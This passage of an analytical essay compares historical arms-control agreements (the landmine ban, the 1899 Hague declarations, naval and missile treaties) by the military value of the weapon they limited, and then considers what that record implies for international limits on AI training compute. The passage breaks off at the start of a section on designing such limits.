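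Some Baltic commanders had recently seen no need to leave the treaty. Ivanova (2026), in *Eastern Europe, Divided by a Mine Wall*, recalls that in 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving. Their commander said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines" and that watching minefields in peacetime would tie up too many people. Estonian officers also thought their country could defend itself while staying in the treaty. Ivanova writes for a research group in Minsk, and Belarus would rather not have mines along its borders, but the commanders made these statements in public.

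The war in Ukraine was already about two years old when the Latvian forces gave their advice, so new evidence about how mines perform is unlikely to explain the whole change by March 2025. The governments may have become more worried about an attack, or more anxious to look determined. By February 2026 Latvia had reported no plans to make or buy mines. It seems to have wanted the option of having mines more than the mines themselves, much like the American Joint Chiefs when they defended their biological weapons factory in 1969.

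### Ukraine and the exit clause

The treaty's withdrawal clause encouraged these governments to act early. A departure takes effect six months after notice, but if the departing state is then at war, it remains bound until the war ends, a condition the ABM Treaty did not have. The mine treaty's drafters presumably wanted to hold states to the ban when they would be most tempted to break it. A government that fears invasion therefore has to leave before the invasion starts, when it cannot yet know whether it will need the mines.

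Ukraine, which had missed its chance to withdraw, told the other members in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. It argued that Russia's mines gave the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage". The treaty has no provision for suspension, and the members formally rejected the move that December at their meeting in Geneva, which Ukraine did not attend. By then Ukraine was probably already using antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual report, found indications of new Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025, including devices apparently dropped by drones, according to UN News (2025).

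So the clause kept Ukraine in the treaty, but Ukraine still had access to mines. The treaty also offered Ukraine and its neighbours little in return for obeying. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state keeps an agreement partly because cheating would lose it the other side's restraint. Russia has accepted looser restrictions on mines under other rules, and a Russian expert cited by Ivanova says Moscow considers these sufficient. But Russia never joined the ban, so its neighbours had no Russian promise to give up mines that they could lose by leaving.

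### Leavers and stayers

Withdrawal from the landmine ban closely tracked exposure to Russia. At the start of 2025, eight members had a land border with Russia. Five of them withdrew, Ukraine tried to suspend its obligations, and only Norway and Belarus did neither. No member without a Russian border withdrew. Norway's border with Russia is short and lies in the Arctic, and Belarus is Russia's ally, so both have less reason than Finland to fear a Russian invasion across their border.

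The treaty had 166 members before the five withdrawals and 162 in June 2026, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026), which implies that one more country had joined. This membership is weaker evidence of lasting restraint than it seems, because most members do not expect an invasion that mines could slow. By the measure Downs and colleagues use, the treaty requires little of those members, though it required much more of Finland after 2022.

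The alternatives available to each country explain less about why it withdrew. When Finland joined the ban, its parliament required the government to replace what the army would lose. According to Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing*, the army bought modernised anti-tank mines, directed fragmentation charges, drones, night-vision equipment and rocket launchers. Finland left the ban even though these substitutes still work. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, an army engineer, told MTV Uutiset that the returning mines were one more addition to the existing system.

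SaferGlobe, a Finnish think tank that opposed withdrawal, argues in its *Statement on the Finnish government proposal to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention* (2025) that this addition may be worth very little. It cites a widespread belief that Finland's defences were stronger after joining the ban than before, because the replacements were so good. But new drones and launchers can improve an army as a whole while leaving it less able to do one task, such as holding infantry in place in a forest.

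SaferGlobe also warned that withdrawal could damage Finland's reputation and alliances. The other Nordic countries remain in the treaty, so their soldiers might have to stay out of exercises that involve mines. Suppliers in member states could refuse to sell materials that might end up in a mine, and foreign governments might hesitate to buy Finnish arms. The diplomatic response has been mild so far. The members who met in Geneva recorded their "regret", which New Zealand and four Latin American countries considered too weak. Leaving together probably helped the withdrawing countries, since critics had no single country to isolate.

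### New production

A state that ends its legal ban on mines still has to buy or make them. Finland destroyed the last of its operational stock in August 2015, keeping only a small number for training and research, and expects its first new mines in 2027. Lithuania plans to spend hundreds of millions of euros on buying and making mines, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention*. In 2025 Polish officials spoke of making between several hundred thousand and a million mines as part of a programme to fortify the eastern border. Komersant's *Finland has withdrawn from the convention banning anti-personnel mines* reports that they also said they would consider exporting some to Ukraine. The plans had grown by November 2026, when Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) put the planned output of Poland and Finland in the millions.

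Cluster munitions may be following the same path as landmines. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports new risks that countries will buy them and that they will spread.

### Have mines become more useful?

Part of the rise in value can be explained without any change in the mines, because a minefield helps a defender only if somebody attacks. If a government raises its estimate of the chance of invasion from, say, 0.1 to 1 percent a year, the expected benefit of the same minefield rises tenfold. The four defence ministers argued in much this way, basing their case on the threat rather than the weapon's performance.

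In the summer of 2023, dense Russian minefields helped stall Ukraine's counter-offensive. The fields mixed antipersonnel and anti-tank mines, and Russian artillery and drones covered them, so nobody can say how much the antipersonnel mines contributed. A country can lay anti-tank mines and cover them with drones without leaving the Mine Ban Treaty.

Ukraine's own behaviour is stronger evidence that mines are still militarily useful. Few governments know better the harm they do, since mines and other unexploded weapons may contaminate almost a quarter of Ukraine's territory, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Yet Ukraine has accepted American mines. In December 2025 its defence ministry also changed its technical requirements to expand production of drone-laid mines, including antipersonnel ones, according to ArmyInform's *Increasing production and codification of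 new types of mines* (2025). A government fighting for survival may overvalue any weapon it can get, but it would be unlikely to expand production of one that its army found useless.

Drones could raise or lower the value of mines. Blagden's objections concerned the cost and danger of laying and watching minefields, and drones reduce both. But SaferGlobe points out that a loitering drone, which waits over an area until an operator picks a target, can do a similar job to a mine under human control. Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, however, said the war had shown that drones had not replaced traditional weapons and that infantry still mattered, according to Ukrinform's *Finland plans to produce anti-personnel mines*.

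Mines may also help the invader more than the defender. SaferGlobe argues that they are most effective for holding occupied land or making an area uninhabitable, as Russia has done in Ukraine, and that they slow an army less if its commanders accept heavy losses. On balance, mines have probably become more valuable to countries that Russia might invade, mainly because invasion seems more likely, but the gain from adding them looks modest for a country as well armed as Finland.

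### The reply from civilian harm

Most defenders of the ban argue that even if mines are useful to armies, the harm to civilians outweighs the gain. Landmine Monitor's researchers counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, the highest figure since 2020, and about 84 percent of them were civilians, according to the Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Mines are also expensive to clear. In the 1990s, removing a mine that cost $3 to buy cost between $200 and $1,000.

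The departing governments can argue that these casualties are weak evidence of how they would use mines, since Myanmar and Syria accounted for half of the total. Finland intends to store its mines unless war comes, and the civilians most at risk from them would be Finns, so its government has a reason to be careful that a militia in a civil war may lack. But Blagden found that even professional armies rarely followed their own rules for minefields once the fighting began. Clearance has also been deadly in Finland. According to SaferGlobe, removing the mines left in Lapland after the Second World War killed 200 people.

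Withdrawal could also do harm abroad by making mines acceptable again, though nobody has yet shown that the European exits led another government to use them. The Government of Canada maintains that the treaty binds its members at all times. That position depends on the harm mines do, which has not fallen. The claim that mines bring armies little benefit was always more likely to become less convincing once European governments began to fear an invasion.

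## Comparing weapons: does low value predict agreement and lasting restraint?

Biological weapons, nuclear tests, missile defences and landmines all had low marginal value for at least some of the states that limited them. These cases alone cannot show that low value makes agreement more likely, because states may have limited valuable weapons just as often. A fairer comparison also has to include weapons that states valued highly, weapons whose value nobody yet knew, and proposals that governments rejected.

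### Eleven agreements

| Agreement | Value when signed | Later change in value | Monitoring | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Low, with an unknown future | Rose with airships and aeroplanes | None, but use is visible | Expired in 1905; most great powers stayed out of the renewal |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Unknown | Rose in 1915, more in hope than in fact | None, but use is visible | Germany sidestepped it in 1915, and both sides soon ignored it |
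| Battleships and aircraft carriers, 1922 | High | Stayed high | Spies and newspapers | Lasted 14 years, until Japan let it expire |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1930 and 1936 | High | Rose further in wartime | None, but sinkings are visible | Collapsed in the Second World War |
| Weapons of mass destruction in orbit, 1967 | Low | Possibly rising | Observation of launches | Has held |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low for the United States, promising to Soviet leaders | Rose with genetic engineering | No inspections | The Soviet Union cheated; the United States did not resume its programme |
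| Missile defence, 1972 | Low against a superpower | Rose against small arsenals | Satellites | The United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Considerable | Rose as China built them | Inspections and satellites | Russia cheated; the United States left in 2019 |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Uncertain, probably modest | No clear change | None | Has held |
| Nuclear tests, 1996 | Low for the United States, higher for China | Probably rose most for China | Worldwide sensors | Not in force, but no signatory has openly tested since signing |
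| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | Low for most members | Rose near Russia after 2022 | Members' own reports | Five members left; most stayed |

States reached agreements at every level of value, so low value is not necessary for agreement. In eight of the eleven cases, the weapon clearly became more valuable, or at least more promising, to some party later: balloons, gas, submarines, biological weapons, missile defence, intermediate-range missiles, nuclear tests and mines. In seven of those eight, at least one such party broke the limit, left it or declined to renew it, although the Soviet Union had decided to cheat on the biological weapons ban before joining it. The nuclear test ban is an exception only if the American accusation against China is wrong.

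Eleven cases are too few for a statistical test. They also aren't independent, since the United States or Russia appears in nearly all of them and one ban can encourage another. Scharre and Lamberth compiled a longer list of more than forty attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules on poisoned arrows to the ban on cluster munitions. It records each attempt's motive and success but doesn't rate the weapon's military value, so it can't settle the question either.

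Two of the columns are vulnerable to circular reasoning. There is little evidence from before signature for blinding lasers and orbital weapons, so a low rating could rest only on the fact that states agreed to do without them. Similarly, a state's departure does not by itself prove that the weapon's value had risen. For mines and missile defence there is separate evidence of a rise, including the invasion of Ukraine and the Senate's vote of 1999. For intermediate-range missiles, Russia was already complaining in 2007 that the treaty did not restrict China.

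### What the Hague conference accepted and refused

The peace conference of 1899 allows an unusually fair comparison because the same delegates voted within a few weeks on limits for very different weapons, so political relations among their governments can hardly explain why some proposals passed and others failed. *The Peace Conference at The Hague*, an American participant's account published the following year, records the votes on the Russian government's proposals. No delegation voted to stop improving field guns beyond the best existing model. The delegates unanimously rejected a ban on more powerful gunpowder and rejected a ban on new high explosives by twelve votes to nine. Nine states voted to forgo automatic muskets, which were well known but which no army yet had, while six voted against and six abstained. Russia was the only great power among the nine, and the proposal went no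 further.

A ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons had more success. A subcommittee voted to make it permanent, but the full committee unanimously cut the term to five years on the motion of the American delegate, Captain Crozier. The delegates reasoned that balloons were so inaccurate that their bombs might hit people uninvolved in the battle, which would not help the attacker. The great powers were willing to give up a weapon of little present use, but the five-year limit preserved their "liberty of action" in case inventors improved it.

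The declaration expired in September 1905, two years after the first aeroplane flight. According to *Hague Peace Convention*, a press report of August 1907, thirty states at the second conference supported renewing it, though Germany did so only on condition that all agreed. Five, including France and Russia, opposed renewal and nine abstained. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* attributes the great powers' new reluctance to progress in flight, and notes that Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the renewal. The renewed declaration was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so on paper it remains in force.

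A German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège about a month after the First World War began, and German airships and aeroplanes later raided Britain 78 times. Scharre and Lamberth treat these attacks as violations of the Hague prohibitions. But the 1899 declaration had expired and Germany had not ratified the one that followed, so the attacks did not break any German commitment about balloons. The ban had ended nine years before the war, when states first had a good reason to want the weapon.

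Two other votes in 1899 complicate the pattern. Many delegates thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts, yet the conference refused to ban them. It did ban bullets that expand in the body, although Britain valued them. The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, said that a man in India had walked to hospital after five ordinary British bullets passed through him. The committee outvoted Britain and the United States by twenty to two. Expanding bullets were not equally valuable to every army, however, and the Dutch preferred ordinary ones because they penetrated jungle and stockades. The votes suggest that states tend to accept limits on weapons they do not yet value, but there were exceptions even within this one conference.

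### The words that gas cylinders escaped

The gas declaration had no expiry date, but its wording was narrow. In *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties renounced projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. An army could comply and still release gas from a cylinder, or argue that a shell containing both gas and shrapnel had more than one object.

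The first trials of gas in war were discouraging. French troops threw tear-gas grenades in August 1914, but the gas dispersed. Germany fired 3,000 shells filled with an irritant at British troops that October, with no effect. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians, but the gas liquefied in the cold.

On 22 April 1915, at Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and released about 170 tons of chlorine. French troops fled, but the Germans hesitated to follow the gas and failed to exploit the gap. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles, but Scharre and Lamberth point out that Germany had already fired gas shells twice. Britain released chlorine from cylinders a few months later, and both sides were soon firing gas shells without any legal excuse.

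Better treaty wording might have delayed the use of gas but is unlikely to have prevented it, because both sides were desperate to break the deadlock and Germany feared that France would use gas first. The armies had fired 66 million gas shells by the end of the war. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than one percent of the war's dead.

### Blinding lasers

In 1995 states again banned a weapon before its military value was proven. Lasers were becoming powerful and portable enough to blind soldiers permanently, and a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibited lasers designed to do so. Scharre and Lamberth report that many armed forces could make such weapons but none has fielded them.

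The protocol avoids the drafting problem of 1899. It covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so a state cannot escape it by giving the weapon a second purpose. Lamberth and Scharre note that it also sets no limit on a laser's power, which new technology could have made obsolete. But the rule depends on intention. A government could build a powerful laser to disable cameras or drones, know that it would also blind people, and deny having designed it to do so.

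The ban on blinding lasers has probably held more because of what it permits than because of how it was drafted. Armies may still use dazzlers, lasers that blind an enemy temporarily. Since even a few minutes of blindness takes a soldier out of the fight, blinding him permanently adds little. The ban has lasted three decades, but no army has yet fought a war in which it badly wanted the banned weapons. By 1914 the gas declaration had also gone fifteen years without a known violation by a major power, and that turned out to be poor evidence of how well it would hold in wartime.

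The ban on orbital weapons of mass destruction has a similar explanation. By 1967 a long-range missile could reach its target in about half an hour, while a bomb in low orbit would pass over a given city only occasionally. States therefore lost little military capability by giving up orbital bombs. Nuclear weapons in orbit may now be becoming more useful, because armed forces depend on satellites, which a nuclear explosion in orbit could disable in large numbers. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a weapon for this purpose, and Russia denied it.

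The Seabed Treaty of 1971, which keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor, shows how low value can ease a dispute over inspections. Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States had much reason to build a nuclear base on the seabed. The Soviet Union wanted every seabed installation open to inspectors, but the United States objected because inspectors would have gained access to its non-nuclear military installations there. The two sides settled for watching from outside, and the United States argued that a nuclear base would be too large to hide.

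### Battleships and intermediate-range missiles

Battleships were the most prestigious weapons of their day when the Washington Naval Treaty limited them in 1922. The treaty fixed the tonnage of large warships at a ratio of 5 for Britain, 5 for the United States, 3 for Japan and 1.75 each for France and Italy. Any of these navies would have gained a good deal from one more battleship if its rivals had built none, but its rivals would have built more too. If the United States had added five ships and Japan three, the ratio would have stayed the same and both countries would have been poorer. A weapon can therefore have a high marginal value to the state that builds it but very little once rivals respond, which gives states a reason to limit weapons they prize.

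That reason applied equally to armies and air forces, which the same powers failed to limit. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how easily each side could observe the other's forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty thought inspections of ship numbers "clearly unnecessary", and a French official said it was hard to lay a keel without the world knowing. But civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers, and countries with conscription could rapidly call up trained men. Only inspectors could have monitored limits on air forces and armies. Britain refused to admit them because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and the United States worried about what Japan might learn of its defences in the Philippines.

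The naval limits expired in 1936, after Japan, which had long resented its smaller share, walked out of the 1935 talks on renewing them. The risk of detection had discouraged secret cheating, but it gave Japan no reason to stay in the agreement.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty also covered weapons that their owners valued, since these missiles could strike with little warning. Trucks moved them, often at night, and satellites could easily lose track of them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have learned about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the two sides agreed on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile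 was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet political leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were using secrecy to hide incompetence more than military strength.

### How far Coe and Vaynman's cases go

Coe and Vaynman tested their model on the interwar talks, the Cold War and Iraq between 1990 and 2003. They chose these cases for their differences in period, weapon and type of state. In each, they looked for evidence of how officials judged the temptation to cheat, their ability to detect cheating and the risks of inspection. They estimate that arms races in the three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

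Iraq is their clearest example of a failure. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, so it could have gained from proving this. But the office that hid these programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether inspections endangered the regime. Most of the visits Iraq obstructed were to his palaces or to that security office, but Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

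The cases are good evidence that fear of inspection can block an agreement both sides would otherwise want, but they are less useful for separating the effect of monitoring from that of military value. Coe and Vaynman compare the failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile numbers with the successful SALT I agreement of 1972, and attribute the difference to better satellites. By 1972, however, the United States had also stopped adding land-based launchers, so it had less to lose from a freeze. The two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles also differed in more than their inspection plans, because Gorbachev came to power between them. The three settings account for a large share of military spending, but they are a small sample and all involve great powers.

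### Rules that broke down in war

Submarines present the opposite problem from battleships, because the rule on submarine attacks failed even though violations were easy to see. Traditional maritime law required a warship to warn a merchant ship before attacking and to see to the safety of the merchant crew. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 applied this requirement to submarines. A submarine's main advantage was its ability to approach unseen. If it surfaced to comply, it was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, and it had no room for survivors. The rule left states free to own submarines but took away most of their value for attacking trade.

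The governments that signed in 1930 had good reason to know this from the First World War. German submarines mostly followed the traditional rules at the start of that war. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to ram submarines, and by January 1917 Germany was sinking ships without warning. In September 1939 Hitler also ordered his navy to obey the rules, but the order eroded within weeks. The United States ordered its navy to wage unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

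But military value cannot explain every such failure. Britain and Germany both entered the Second World War hoping to avoid using gas or attacking each other's cities. They kept gas off the battlefield, but restraint in bombing collapsed after German aircraft lost their way on the night of 24 August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler retaliated with the Blitz. Scharre and Lamberth argue that bombing cities was no more effective than gas, and that the difference lay in the rules. "No gas" was simple, and leaders could keep the gas in storage under their own control. But a lost crew could accidentally break a rule that allowed bombing factories but not the houses around them.

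They are probably right about the accident, but bombing had looked more attractive than gas beforehand. British air commanders had spent years preparing to break German morale by bombing, and greatly overestimated its effect. By 1939 few people expected that much of gas. Britain planned to use it against ports if Germany invaded, but preferred explosives against troops on the beaches. The comparison therefore supports both clear rules and low expected value as reasons for restraint.

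The best systematic evidence on wartime restraint comes from the political scientist James Morrow, who examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. As Lamberth and Scharre summarise his work, violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Domestic institutions made democracies somewhat more likely to keep obeying a treaty that their enemy had broken, but Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

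Morrow's sample is much larger than the table's, but it covers conduct during wars. A state deciding in peacetime whether to build a weapon has more time, and often less at stake. His study also looks at violations in general, so it does not show whether reciprocity matters more for useful weapons than for useless ones. His result does help explain why the American renunciation of biological weapons is unusual. The United States kept to it even after accusing the Soviet Union of cheating, which would be rare in the wars he studied.

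### When governments change

Military value and monitoring do little to explain why an agreement comes in one year and not another. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman proposes that political upheaval inside a rival state creates the opportunity. She uses "upheaval" to mean events that might change foreign policy, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protest. Such events make outsiders less sure of their existing beliefs about the rival.

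If a government is 90 percent sure that its rival would cheat, an agreement looks pointless. If a new leader takes over and the estimate falls towards 50 percent, an agreement may be worth the risk, provided it comes with strict monitoring. Vaynman calls this path "risking". In the other path, which Vaynman calls "hedging", a government that had trusted its rival becomes less certain and wants to put an informal understanding in writing, with light monitoring. In both cases uncertainty makes a formal agreement more likely, even when nobody knows whether the new leader is better or worse than the last.

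She catalogued about 225 agreements since 1713 and combines these data with case histories. She opens with the 1987 missile treaty. That September, Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what the Iran-Contra scandal and Republican losses in the 1986 elections meant for Reagan. The treaty that followed had unusually strict inspections, as the theory predicts.

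Her argument is a useful rival to explanations based on military value, because a weapon's usefulness need not change when a government does. It also fits the timing of the American germ-weapons decision, which came ten months after Nixon took office. But governments change so often that a recent upheaval is easy to find before almost any agreement, so the statistical comparison matters more than the examples. Some causes of upheaval, such as a failing economy, can also make weapons less affordable on their own. The catalogue includes settlements imposed on defeated countries, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and a loser's signature on one of these is little evidence of what it wanted. Her argument also concerns when states sign agreements, so it does not explain which agreements last.

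### What makes restraint last

Some limits last because the need for the weapon never returns. Japan's Tokugawa rulers largely gave up firearms for about 250 years, while the country faced no serious foreign threat. Henry VIII of England restricted guns to the rich in 1523 but allowed them to every male aged 16 or older twenty years later, when he went to war with France. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference mainly to Japan's security.

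Good detection helps only against secret cheating. It worked for battleships and for the large radars that the ABM Treaty restricted, and its absence made the Soviet biological programme possible. It did not stop submarine commanders or the five governments that left the landmine ban, because they were not trying to hide.

Fear of retaliation in kind can restrain a state that doesn't mind being seen to break a ban. During the Second World War, Japan used small amounts of gas against China, which had none, while the powers that could have gassed each other held back. The landmine ban lacked this protection near Russia, which had never joined. The treaties on missile defence and intermediate-range missiles had this protection between Washington and Moscow, but not against North Korea or China. An agreement between two countries is easier to reach, but a third country that never accepted it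 can undermine it.

A state that destroys its stocks of a weapon needs time to rebuild them. American officials expected a closed germ-weapons plant to take years to reopen, and Finland is still waiting for its first new mines. The delay matters most if a crisis is likely to end before the new weapons are ready, and less if the expertise survives in permitted work. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles but continued to build other missiles, and Russia was later able to make a banned type.

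A good substitute reduces the pressure to return to what a state has given up, as long as someone pays to maintain the substitute. Simulation has reduced the pressure to resume American nuclear testing, and dazzlers seem to do the same for blinding lasers. Finland also replaced its mines, but wanted them back when the threat grew. The difference may be that the Finnish army wanted to add to its defences, whereas American scientists believed they would learn little from another nuclear test.

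The effect of stigma is harder to isolate, because the most stigmatised weapons also tend to be less useful. Gas still has some value, since it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks that restrict their sight and breathing, yet most armies forgo it. Egel and Vaynman point out that Syria's use of chemical weapons did not prompt widespread imitation. Expanding bullets are better evidence. Police forces use them widely because they stop people more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander, but armies mostly avoid them. Even the United States, which never joined the 1899 ban, has used them only in narrow roles such as hostage rescue. A small military advantage does not seem to be enough to make armies abandon long-standing restraint.

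The 1899 declarations allowed states to leave with a year's notice, and the ABM and landmine treaties with only six months'. But a dissatisfied state does not always use its right to leave. Instead of withdrawing from the 1987 missile treaty, Russia tested a banned missile, much as the Soviet Union had joined the biological weapons ban and ignored it. Leaving openly frees a rival to rearm, whereas a state that cheats in secret can hope that its rival will keep to the treaty for a few more years.

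## What the record implies for limits on AI

This history offers the most hope for limits on AI if scaling plateaus, so that ten times as much training compute produces only a slightly better model. A government that accepted a ceiling on the size of training runs would then give up little, much as the United States gave up little by agreeing to end nuclear tests in 1996. It would also have less to fear from a rival's secret training run, so modest monitoring might be enough.

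The argument is reasonable, and the cases of the seabed, orbital weapons and nuclear tests give it some support. A plateau would also reduce what companies lost by obeying limits, since larger training runs would bring them few new products to sell. But the argument depends on a plateau, and AI capability showed no sign of one in December 2026.

### AI capability in December 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above the previous best. The score was above the trend since late 2024, which was already steeper than the trend before it. They caution that Fable's score is "just one data point".

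The index shows that models are improving but not why. Better algorithms could raise the scores even if larger training runs added little, so a record score doesn't prove that the marginal value of training compute is high. Spending is further evidence of that value. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months since 2024. Companies would hardly buy chips at this rate if they expected little from them, although they use some to run existing models for customers. Growth was faster in 2023, and signs of a further slowdown since then are not statistically significant.

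The best models still have shortcomings. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This could mean the index overstates how useful the models are. It could also mean the next improvement will be worth more than the last, because a model that can replace a skilled employee may be far more valuable than one that falls slightly short. The value of a missile force similarly rose sharply once it was large enough to survive a surprise attack.

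### How a plateau could end

Even if training compute lost its marginal value, better algorithms could restore it. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a developer who obeyed a fixed ceiling could, after three years, train a model that would have required 16 times the ceiling at the start. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the ceiling by about 60 percent every year.

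Cheating would become cheaper too. Lamberth and Scharre also report that hardware performance was doubling every two and a half years. If the same money bought twice as much computing over that period, a forbidden training run that cost $1 billion when the parties signed would cost about $27 million three years later. In the bargaining model, k would fall and λ would probably rise, so monitoring that was adequate at first would soon be too weak. These rates may not apply to today's models. A ceiling could also slow algorithmic progress if researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms.

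A new training method can have a more sudden effect. According to Bogaart and colleagues, progress on the index sped up after AI companies added a reasoning feature to their models in late 2024. A government that had concluded in mid-2024 that AI was levelling off, and had signed a treaty on that basis, would soon have had reason to regret it. Soviet officials made the opposite judgment about biological weapons in 1971, when they expected genetic engineering to make these old weapons more useful.

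Developers can also get more from a model by using more compute when they run it, which a ceiling on training would not restrict. Lamberth and Scharre wrote in 2023 that training is the best stage at which to control access, because running a trained model generally takes much less compute than training it. Once developers release a model, or someone steals it, other people can use it with far less hardware than it took to train. In Epoch's recent offline experiments, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human input. It failed against Chrome. A limit on future training runs would not restrict models like this that are already in circulation.

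### Civilian value and private owners

An antipersonnel mine has no civilian use, so a state that stops valuing mines militarily loses almost nothing by banning them. AI is different because the same model can plan an attack or summarise medical research. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and liken banning it entirely to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge language models in their papers almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

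If the gains from larger training runs levelled off generally, their civilian and military value would fall together. But military value could also fall alone, for example if armies found cheap countermeasures to AI-guided weapons. A compute limit would then harm the rest of the economy much more than the armed forces. Even a slightly better model can be worth a lot to a company if it attracts customers from a competitor. A larger training run is in this way like a battleship in 1922, which was valuable to its owner until other navies built one too. Companies might therefore accept a limit, but only if it also bound their competitors, including foreign ones.

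*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) discusses three contrasts that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead that of AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical plants, while AI is digital. AI also changes so quickly that the technology may have moved on before diplomats finish negotiating.

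The second contrast seems overstated for the most advanced models, which require very large numbers of chips, but the first is a serious obstacle. Nixon could close the germ-weapons factory at Pine Bluff because the government owned it and the Chemical Corps had few powerful allies. AI companies own their models and have investors to satisfy. The US government funded stockpile stewardship partly to win its weapons laboratories' consent to a nuclear test ban, and it might have to offer private companies more.

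### A technology in the "dead zone"

Civilian use does not always prevent arms control. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use. The paper argues that two properties of a technology matter most. One is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use it, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might learn.

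| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements with little or restricted inspection |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Production of nuclear material: intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites: the "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and found that states reached almost no agreements on the five in the "dead zone," where the trade-off between transparency and security is most severe. The main exception was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. The software may be the only way to tell whether a system is military, and a government that let inspectors examine it could expose many other weapons and products that rely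 on the same software.

Vaynman and Volpe sorted only five technologies, and they already knew how the negotiations had ended. But officials at the time described the same problem. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, because spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that inspections could create an unacceptable risk by revealing information.

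A technology can also move from one category to another. When the United States proposed freezing missile numbers in 1964, the Soviet Union was launching missiles and space rockets with the same boosters from the same sites, and American negotiators wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and looked different from space rockets, so the United States could do without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, and both explanations may be partly right. Spacecraft moved in the opposite direction. American officials thought in the 1960s that they could recognise a bomb in orbit, but by the late 1970s a craft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

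A compute limit on every large training run could avoid part of the problem, because inspectors would not have to decide which runs were military. Lamberth and Scharre suggest the same approach for swarms of small armed drones, which states could ban whether or not the drones use AI. Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile partly because it would have been harder to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. But a limit that covers everything also restricts civilian uses, and exempting them would make the limit harder to check.

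Chips are easier to monitor than software. A government can change its software within minutes of an inspector's departure, but a developer of the most advanced models has to assemble thousands of chips and run them for weeks. Lamberth and Scharre argue that chip controls can work even if a violator obtains a few chips, because training a leading model takes many more. This advantage shrinks as algorithms and chips improve.

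### Designing a limit for a value that may return

The history of other weapons suggests some ways to design an AI limit. These are inferences from a few cases, most involving weapons that improved more slowly than AI.

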